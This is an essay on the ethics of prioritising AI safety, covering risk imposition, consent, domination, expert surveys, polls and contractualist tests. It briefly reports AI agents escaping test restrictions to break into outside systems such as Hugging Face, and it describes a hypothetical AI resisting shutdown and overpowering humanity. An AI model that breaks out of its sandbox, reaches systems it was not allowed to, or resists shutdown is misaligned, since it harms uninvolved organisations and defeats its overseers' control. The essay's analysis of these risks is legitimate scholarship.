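# The ethical case for prioritising AI safety: duties to affected people and precaution

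## Who is affected by advanced AI and what is asked on their behalf

The ethical case for prioritising AI safety is a set of arguments that the companies building artificial intelligence, and the governments with power over them, owe protection to the people whose lives the technology changes. Some defenders appeal to rights and consent, others to negligence or insurance against disaster. They want more money, staff, testing and safeguards, and delay where necessary, to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. Critics answer that delay also harms people, that appeals to caution give no usable guidance, or that if one company holds back, a rival will do the work instead.

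Most of the dispute concerns "frontier" systems, the most capable models of the day. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop them. These models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running software and using the internet. Part of the dispute concerns superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks and that nobody has yet built.

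### The people affected

Users are the most obvious group affected. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain and gets a confident wrong answer may put off seeing a doctor. Users did at least choose the product, though few know how often it is wrong.

Third parties made no such choice. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' working systems.

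Workers stand to lose income. In an Associated Press report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, described a future in which self-driving trucks run day and night on the interstate. This harm differs morally from a break-in because societies ordinarily let competitors put people out of work, so a lost job doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged the worker.

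A large enough disaster, such as an AI-enabled pandemic or a general loss of human control over AI, would endanger everyone alive. People not yet born would inherit its consequences, for instance a world in which humans no longer make the important decisions. If humanity went extinct, they would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that harms anyone. They also disagree about whose claims come first.

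The people exposed to these harms are mostly not the people who can prevent them, and much of the ethical case for prioritising AI safety rests on this mismatch. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts, who saw vulnerability spread widely across users and the public but placed responsibility mainly on frontier developers and those who govern them.

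### Risk, uncertainty and irreversible harm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. She illustrates the last with a model that has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

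Calculating the expected harm from an action requires both the probability of the harm and its severity. Decision theorists often reserve "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known and use "uncertainty" where nobody has well-founded probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, but there are no such records for superintelligence. Philosophers call exposing another person to a chance of harm "risk imposition", whether or not the probability is known and whether or not the harm occurs.

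Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo or make good without unacceptable sacrifice. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can reset, a patient's death is irreversible. Such harm is also quite ordinary, so the case for treating AI with more caution than cars has to rest on the scale of the harm as well as its irreversibility.

The most severe possible harm is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its exact boundary is a matter of choice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a loss of political control alone, in which AI systems govern but people still run their private lives. Kate Vredenburgh, replying to them, would add a world in which people survive with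 very low wellbeing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. An estimate of the probability of "doom" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies which of these outcomes it covers.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also shows how a danger that looks negligible in any one month soon becomes significant if it persists. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in any month, given that it has not happened yet, is about 0.01. Over a year these monthly hazards add up to H = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11%. At the same rate, the probability would reach 75% after about eleven and a half years.

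### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a single event in which a superintelligent system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from achieving that goal, and overpowers humanity. Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk and distinguishes it from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Vredenburgh compares decisive risk to nuclear war, which the few people who control the weapons could start deliberately, and accumulative risk to a financial crisis. No single bank causes such a crisis, and the financial system loses resilience for years before anything visibly breaks.

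Kasirzadeh illustrates the slower path with a story set in 2040. Fabricated content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. The story is a thought experiment, so it shows that such a path is coherent but not how likely it is.

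If the accumulative picture is even partly right, the harms to users and workers described above may be early steps towards extinction. Safety work would also have to examine how thousands of deployed systems interact, since a developer may learn nothing about this from testing one model before release. Vredenburgh suggests looking to the stress tests that central banks run. She warns that an accumulative danger may give no early sign, because a weakening system can keep absorbing shocks until it reaches a tipping point.

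### Why catastrophe gets a hearing

Many of the warnings come from people who build the systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites several, including a 2023 statement in which hundreds of prominent signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who works on alignment (making an AI's goals match what its developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. According to *Who Can Say No?*, he also said that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*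 (2026) records higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave about 50% with no stated time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

These are individuals, and people who speak up on such a subject are unlikely to be typical. Surveys give a broader picture. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers:

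| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A good deal therefore depends on which row describes the world. The slow one already looks doubtful, since Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Unlike one about extinction, the question also covers disasters from which humanity would recover. It leaves out a loss of control in which few people die. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050.

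The figure that commentators still quote most comes from an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the median chance they gave to extinction or a similar outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Their answers varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to one version of the question and found a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0 to 70%.

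Other surveys vary in how pessimistic they are. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, of whom 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). They answered in summer 2024, before there were models that reason at length before replying. Their answers are also compatible with the gloomier figures, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still give extinction a 5% chance. The panel of 272 experts was far more pessimistic, giving each of 18 AI risks, out of 24, a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, even a 10% chance for each would make the chance of at least one such outcome about 85%. The panel's estimates are therefore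 consistent with the 62% by 2050 above only if the 18 risks overlap heavily.

The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such probabilities and that stating them as percentages gives them unearned authority. AI Impacts, which runs the 2023 survey and its successors, largely concedes that the estimates are unreliable. But it replies that every policy on AI, including rushing ahead, already relies on somebody's guess, and that the survey at least shows that some people working in the field are worried. Both positions seem right. The estimates are too unreliable for fine calculations, but they make it hard to treat the chance of catastrophe as zero.

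### The argument

Stated in its simplest form, the case for prioritising safety runs as follows.

1. AI exposes people to serious harm they have not chosen.
2. Those who expose others to such harm, or have the power to prevent it, owe them care.
3. Uncertainty does not cancel this duty, least of all where the harm is irreversible.
4. Safety effort reduces the harm at a proportionate cost.
5. So safety effort should take priority over speed where they conflict.

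The first premise does not depend on extinction, since the break-ins of 2026 already show AI agents affecting people who never agreed to deal with them. Experts dispute how serious such harm can become. The second premise gives two grounds for a duty. Developers create the danger, while states mostly have the power to limit it, and it isn't obvious that these grounds call for equal care.

Premise three rules out uncertainty as a complete excuse but leaves open how much an uncertain harm should weigh. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise four, where "proportionate" has to account for everything people lose by waiting, including medicines that arrive later. Someone can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion because people would lose too much or because the effort would achieve nothing.

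An advocate can also cheat by using small, well-documented harms to establish the first premise, extinction to argue irreversibility, and the price of a few more tests to discuss cost. The argument is sound only if it refers to the same harm and the same safety effort throughout.

### Three meanings of "priority"

The conclusion is ambiguous too, because people who want safety to "come first" are asking for quite different things.

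The mildest demand is to spend more on researchers, computing power for safety experiments, and outside scrutiny. A company could do all this without delaying any release. One example of outside scrutiny is the permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic that Amodei promised third-party evaluators in September 2026.

A stricter demand is that developers show a system to be safe before releasing it. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so critics no longer have to demonstrate a danger before a product is held back. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes and argues for mandatory testing, with power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. But a rule about release would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face, because they were in internal training and testing.

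The third demand is to slow or stop development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and calls for a halt that binds all relevant companies and governments. Slowing and stopping can also differ in effect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. This danger depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. Slowing development spreads it over a longer period but doesn't reduce it unless researchers use the extra time to learn how to make the next model safer.

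Public opinion leans towards the middle of this range. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, and a September 2026 poll covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. It is unclear whether a slowdown is achievable. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the US Treasury's position that America can't pause because China won't.

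## Exposing people to risk: rights and consent

The argument's second premise is that anyone who exposes others to serious harm owes them care. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, it is fairly clear who can complain and about what. But most of what advocates of AI safety fear has not happened and may never happen. Has a company wronged anyone if it releases a model that might have caused a disaster but did not?

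### A danger that comes to nothing

*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) sets out the standard test case. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called this a "pure" risk, meaning one that never turns into harm. Almost everyone thinks the man acted wrongly. Smith argues that the act also looks like a violation of the sleeper's rights, because no amount of fun could justify it, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could fairly punish it. But it is hard to say which right was violated, because the sleeper was neither injured nor frightened.

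The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein holds that being put at risk is itself a harm, while Stephen Perry has argued against this view. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, explains Perry's reasoning with a toxin that makes 25% of exposed workers ill because they have some unknown susceptibility. Each worker either has the susceptibility or doesn't. The 25% figure therefore describes the group, and on Perry's reasoning the risk does not harm a worker who was never going to fall ill.

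Steigleder thinks that exposing someone to a risk can violate their rights whether or not the risk counts as a harm. Suppose someone finds a pistol on a table and, without knowing whether it is loaded, points it at a companion and pulls the trigger. The pistol turns out to be empty, so there was never any danger. Pulling the trigger was still wrong, because what matters is what a reasonable person would have assumed at the time. Likewise, if researchers established in 2040 that no AI model of the 2020s could have caused a catastrophe, developers who released those models without knowing this could not cite the discovery in their defence. They would have to show that fear of a catastrophe was already unreasonable when they released the models.

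### Why the right can't be absolute

The simplest explanation of the roulette case is that people have a right against exposure to risk. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, calls this the Risk Thesis. If nothing could justify infringing this right, it would absurdly forbid driving through a town, because every drive slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies. It would also forbid making toast, since a toaster can start a fire that kills the neighbours. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls this the "Paralysis Problem" and examines two solutions. The right could apply only above some threshold of risk, or good enough reasons could justify infringing it, with a duty to compensate.

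In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how probable a harm must be before imposing the risk of it violates someone's rights, and he doubted that anyone could set a threshold on principle. Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that the natural-rights tradition treats even the theft of a pin as a violation. If there is no minimum size for a harm to count as a violation, it is unclear why there should be a minimum probability.

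Thresholds also give the wrong answers. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000, and the man with the revolver first picks it at random from 100,000 six-chambered guns, only one of which contains a bullet. The risk is now one in 600,000, yet Smith thinks a bystander could still use force to stop him. Or suppose a landowner can dump a chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those figures would permit only the river, although dumping there has about a 63% chance of harming somebody. This matters for AI because a popular model exposes enormous numbers of people to small risks. If it gave each of a billion users a one-in-a-million chance of death, it would kill about a thousand of them, even though the risk to each user would fall below most plausible thresholds.

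McCarthy therefore keeps the right against all risks but denies that rights are absolute. Someone who suddenly needs a drug to survive may take it from an absent neighbour's supply, although the neighbour owns it and is owed compensation. Similarly, a risky act is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person at risk. McCarthy measures that burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. The pleasure of a Sunday drive can justify a one-in-a-million risk to someone who lives by the road. Speeding requires a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital, and in normal circumstances nothing justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation without consent.

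Thomson, whose work on rights McCarthy builds on, rejected this conclusion. She found it odd to say that a motorist infringes the rights of everyone she passes. Smith adds that rights count for little if a wish for toast can outweigh them. McCarthy suspects that such objections are left over from the belief that rights are absolute, and thinks people may not take tiny risks to large crowds seriously enough.

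A more awkward problem is that firing a revolver with one bullet in a million chambers at someone exposes them to the same risk as the Sunday drive, and could give the gunman just as much pleasure. McCarthy, developing a suggestion of Thomson's, argues that the two differ in intention, because the gunman means to endanger someone and the driver doesn't. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who is offered toast if he will play the million-chamber game on a stranger. The man only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but he is hardly better than the gunman. If Smith is right, AI developers can't clear themselves simply by pointing out that they want the product and not the danger, though they can still point out that a frontier model is much more valuable than the man's breakfast.

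Nozick suggested that driving and mining differ from roulette because they have social value and are a normal part of life. Smith doubts that normality matters, since making toast would be no more objectionable if few people did it, and a lethal lottery would be no more acceptable if it were a village tradition. If normality did matter, a company could make its risks more acceptable just by spreading its product quickly.

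John Oberdiek argues that the sleeper loses some autonomy even though the danger passed unnoticed. On his account, risk removes safe options, much as hidden traps restrict where a person can walk even if she never steps on one. A reviewer in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell (2013) objects that a risk "limits" options only in a metaphorical sense. Steigleder argues that what matters must be the danger, not the lost option, because a fenced-off hole in the pavement also removes an option and nobody thinks it violates their rights. Oberdiek's account also seems to fit the sleeper poorly, because the sleeper wasn't about to choose anything.

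McCarthy and Steigleder handle unnoticed risk more convincingly, since both judge an act by the risk it posed beforehand. But their standards, a "sufficient reason" and a good that "sufficiently outweighs" the burden, don't specify how much a company needs to offer, or to whom.

### Hansson's criterion

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that adding up benefits and risks leaves out how they are distributed. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause fewer deaths on average, 0.9 rather than ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one person.

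Hansson therefore starts with a prima facie right against exposure to risk, one that holds unless something overrides it, and asks what could override it. A benefit to society is not enough, because a company could then endanger some people to enrich others. Requiring every risky act to benefit the person it endangers would be too strict, since a stranger's drive through Stockholm does not benefit the pedestrians along the route. He instead judges the whole practice. People put up with the danger from other people's cars because they can drive too. They can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, someone who lives beside one factory may use products from a second factory, whose neighbours buy from the first.

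A practice can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which the upper class lives safely while the lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only marginally better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds a fairness condition, so that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

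Frontier AI does not fit this criterion as well as driving does. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but almost nobody can impose on OpenAI or Anthropic a risk like the one these companies may impose on everyone else. The benefits are uneven too. A programmer who uses the models every day and owns shares in their makers benefits a lot. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, may get cheaper goods but lose his livelihood. A farmer without internet access has gained little so far but would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction.

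Developers could come closer to meeting Hansson's criterion by reducing the risk, and governments could do so by spreading the gains, so the criterion does not condemn AI development outright. It is also vague, as Hansson accepts in calling it preliminary. "Advantage" is the hardest part to pin down because it depends on what the system is compared with. Today's race may well leave most people better off than they would be without AI, but it may leave them worse off than a slower, more careful programme that delivers the same medicines a few years later. People who agree on the rest of the criterion could therefore still disagree about AI because they compare it with different alternatives.

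### Who decides and who bears the risk

One way to apply the criterion is to ask who decides on a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. Hansson and Jonathan Wolff developed this method for risks in general, and Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply it to AI. For the release of a frontier model, the roles look roughly like this:

| Group | Decides? | Benefits? | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
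| The developer's leaders and investors | Leaders decide, under pressure from investors | Yes, through profit and influence | Mainly to a catastrophe |
| Users | Only on whether to use the product | Yes | To errors and to a catastrophe |
| Organisations that AI agents break into | No | Often, as users themselves | Yes |
| Workers whom AI replaces | No | Through cheaper goods and services | Yes, through lost income |
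| People who never use AI | No | Indirectly, if at all | To a catastrophe |
| Regulators | Where the law lets them | Not directly | As members of the public |

Economists call it a negative externality when one party makes a decision and benefits from it while others bear the risk. This creates a moral hazard, since people are more willing to take chances at others' expense. A developer can also take on risk from its users. Douglas and colleagues mention that Microsoft promised to pay users' legal costs if what they make with some of its AI tools infringes copyright. No company could make such a promise about extinction. But extinction would also kill the developer's own staff, so the moral hazard is weaker for extinction than for break-ins or job losses. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to be careful, but this does not mean that the other people at risk have consented.

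Douglas and colleagues also draw on the account of domination in Maheshwari and Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022). In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is unfree if she lives at the mercy of someone else's will, even if that person treats her well. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that some risks wrong people in the same way. They describe residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 threw rocks at the self-driving cars Google was testing there. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

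On this account, exposing someone to a risk is dominating if three conditions hold. The person imposing the risk has more power than the person exposed, or at least temporary control over whether the other lives. The exposed person depends on the imposer's decisions and can't easily escape. The imposer's power is also arbitrary, meaning that the exposed person has no effective control over how it is used. A robotaxi passenger chose to get in, and the company is accountable to her as a customer. A pedestrian on the same street didn't choose the risk and, apart from traffic law, has little control over what the company does. The account also covers the sleeping victim of Russian roulette, who was at the gunman's mercy whether or not the gun went off.

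If domination is what makes a risk wrong, a developer cannot fully remedy the wrong by being careful. The developer may have an excellent safety policy, but if it can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, the public still depends on its goodwill. Enforceable rules that the exposed people can help to shape would change this relationship, even if the probability of harm stayed the same. The account therefore helps to explain who should have a say. Its weakness is that it does not explain how much risk they should accept, since people with full control over a project could still approve a reckless one.

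### The taxi driver at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström uses one example to illustrate both the size of the risk and people's lack of a say in it. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when a bridge begins to lift ahead. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5. He identifies three differences and thinks all of them make the duty of restraint stronger for Altman than for the driver.

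The chance of the crash is known, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. This does not obviously favour restraint, since the true probability could be far below 1% as well as above it. Whether it does depends on whether ignorance is itself a reason for caution.

The stakes are also far higher for AI, since four people could die in the taxi and some eight billion if an AI went rogue. But as Häggström says, a useful model also does far more good than saving five minutes. From the point of view of one person at risk, the trade depends on how large her own risk is and what she gets in return, not on how many others are in the car. Much of the taxi case's force comes from the absurdity of accepting a 1% chance of death to save five minutes. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. That passenger might beg the driver to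 jump while the other two beg the driver not to. People with incurable diseases are in a similar position with AI, if they believe it will find a cure in time.

The last difference is that the driver asks for permission, while Altman, according to Häggström, has sought it from very few of the people whose lives are at stake, and perhaps from none. This difference holds up best because it doesn't depend on the probability of harm or on how much good the model does.

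Häggström was writing in August 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. The company has since released it and several stronger models without a catastrophe. It could still have been wrong to release them, just as a driver who lands the jump could have been wrong to try it. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that the risk from those models was small, but it is weaker evidence about the next model, which will be able to do more.

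### From individual to collective consent

Häggström concludes that the medical model of informed consent is unsuitable for technologies that affect whole societies. Under that model, a patient learns the risks of a treatment and can then refuse it. Applied to AI, the same rule would let any one person on Earth stop a release. It would also block most other activities. Hansson notes that he and his neighbour could each forbid what the other does, such as driving or heating a house with coal, leaving what he calls "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts this, along with Hansson's view that consent without a right to opt out should not be called "informed consent".

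McCarthy holds that someone with a good enough reason may impose a risk without consent, but should still ask first unless asking would be unduly onerous. Asking is often unduly onerous because the people at risk are numerous and hard to identify. Nobody could ask eight billion people individually, but asking voters or their representatives is much easier, so the difficulty does not justify asking nobody. Philosophers have also proposed hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to under fair conditions, which is close to the contractualist test of whether a principle is justifiable to each person.

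Häggström wants collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and an electorate that understands it. He saw no sign of either in 2025. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, reaches a similar position by considering a bystander hit by a self-driving car. Unlike the car's owner, who signed forms to buy it, the bystander never signed anything. Green thinks a consent form for every American would be hopelessly impractical and looks to elected officials and a society-wide debate instead.

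Neither explains in much detail what would count as consent. Voting for a party that mentions AI somewhere in its programme seems far from enough. If the medical model is any guide, voters or legislators would need a definite proposal, such as allowing a company to train a system of a certain capability under certain safeguards. They would also need someone other than the company to inform them about the risks, a real option to refuse, and a way to withdraw their approval. A licensing law could meet these conditions, as could a referendum followed by regular review.

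Even then, a majority could approve a risk that falls mainly on a minority, so Hansson's demand for a fair share of the benefits would still matter after a vote. One country also cannot consent for the others. Most leading AI developers are American, but about 96% of the people whom human extinction would kill live outside the United States.

### What the public has said

The best-known demand for collective consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer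 Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among its supporters. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates.

The second condition is unusual because it would keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. That makes sense if people are entitled to a say in how AI transforms their societies as well as to protection from accidents. But the statement does not specify how, or in which countries, to measure "buy-in". Signatories also differ in how they describe the proposal. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. As worded, however, the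 statement calls for a ban on development, with conditions for lifting it.

In the institute's own poll of Americans, published alongside the statement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since someone can reject unregulated development, or be unsure about it, and still want superintelligence soon.

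Pollsters who are not campaigning on the issue have found similar unease. In autumn 2026, 64% of American adults told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, in line with earlier results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that in February 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. A YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

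The wording of the questions limits what we can infer from these numbers. A question about pace does not mention the downsides of a slowdown, and a person can be concerned about a threat that she considers unlikely. Support for independent standards is the closest of these results to a policy choice, but a person can support such standards and still favour fast development. In the September CBS News poll, Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and they were also optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring.

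A defender of the AI companies can correctly reply that poll respondents who say "too fast" have not refused anything, and they might change their minds if slowing down meant a later cancer drug. But if exposing people to risk requires their consent, nobody has to prove that they refused, just as a surgeon may not operate merely because the patient hasn't said no. The polls at least make it hard to claim that the public has tacitly approved the present pace.

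The defender could object that the public never voted on the car or the internet either. Societies normally allow new technologies and deal with the problems later, treating them, in Green's words, as "innocent until proven guilty". This works tolerably well when people can learn from the failures and repair the damage. Whether AI deserves the same treatment therefore depends on how bad its failures could be, and an appeal to consent can't settle that.

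The more than one billion people who already choose to use AI have consented, at most, to the risks of the products they use. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to the training of a much stronger model, and she can't consent for her neighbours, just as a robotaxi passenger can't consent for pedestrians. Some users have little choice because their employers expect them to use AI. Using AI also doesn't imply approving of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, yet more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that use was rising while opinions of AI were getting worse.

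Widespread use of AI is relevant to Hansson's criterion. People presumably keep using a technology they distrust because they benefit from it, which is evidence that the system works to their advantage, but not that people who bear the risk without using AI benefit or that anyone's share of the benefits is fair.

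## Whether the risk can be justified to each person who bears it

Hansson's criterion is whether a system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage, but it gives little help when people gain and lose by different amounts. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a way to settle such conflicts. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if no principle permitting it could be justified to each person affected. An AI developer would have to defend its conduct separately to each person it endangers.

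### Comparing complaints one by one

Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the act. A person can't reasonably reject a principle merely because it burdens her, since every alternative might burden somebody else more. But she can reject it if some alternative would leave nobody with a burden as heavy as hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object only on their own behalf, so they can't combine many small complaints into one large one.

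Scanlon illustrates this with Jones, a technician who is suffering agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup for millions of viewers. If we added up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience would outweigh his agony. A contractualist compares Jones with each viewer separately and would stop the broadcast, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much as he would. Nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance, and it would be hard to justify Jones's suffering to him by appealing to it.

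Some philosophers hold a "partially aggregative" view, on which weaker complaints can add up against a stronger one, but only if each is strong enough to be "relevant" to it. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of saving either one person from death or ten from quadriplegia. Many people would save the ten, and on this view that can be right because quadriplegia is relevant to death. Missing part of a football match isn't, so complaints of that kind can't add up against a death.

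### The vaccination case

Jones is certain to suffer if nobody helps him, but most harms from AI are uncertain. Contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed. The philosopher Johann Frick devised the standard example, which Rüger (2018) sets out in detail in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines, and only one vaccine can be produced.

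| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 children, already identified, die | Certain death | Death |

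On the ex ante reading, we judge each vaccine by the prospects it gives each child beforehand. If death counts as 0, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and full health as 10, Vaccine 1 gives a child an expected value of 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about that child would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. If a child then died, the people who chose Vaccine 2 could still tell her parents that they had done what was best for her on the evidence.

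The ex post reading is based on the harms people will actually suffer. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and the chance that none will is practically zero. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who walks on crutches, so an ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1. The two readings agree that Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3, because under Vaccine 3 both the victims and their fate are known in advance. They disagree about Vaccine 2, under which some children will almost certainly die but no particular child is likely to.

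### Trouble for both readings

Frick's argument for the ex ante reading is attractive, but on that reading, whether you must save someone can depend on whether you know who is in danger. Rüger imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them reinforced. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurement at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should save her on both readings. If the boxes are opaque, shooting at the ordinary box gives every hostage an expected value of about 9.62, and shooting at the others gives about 9.52, so an ex ante contractualist must let someone die whom she would have saved if the glass had been clear.

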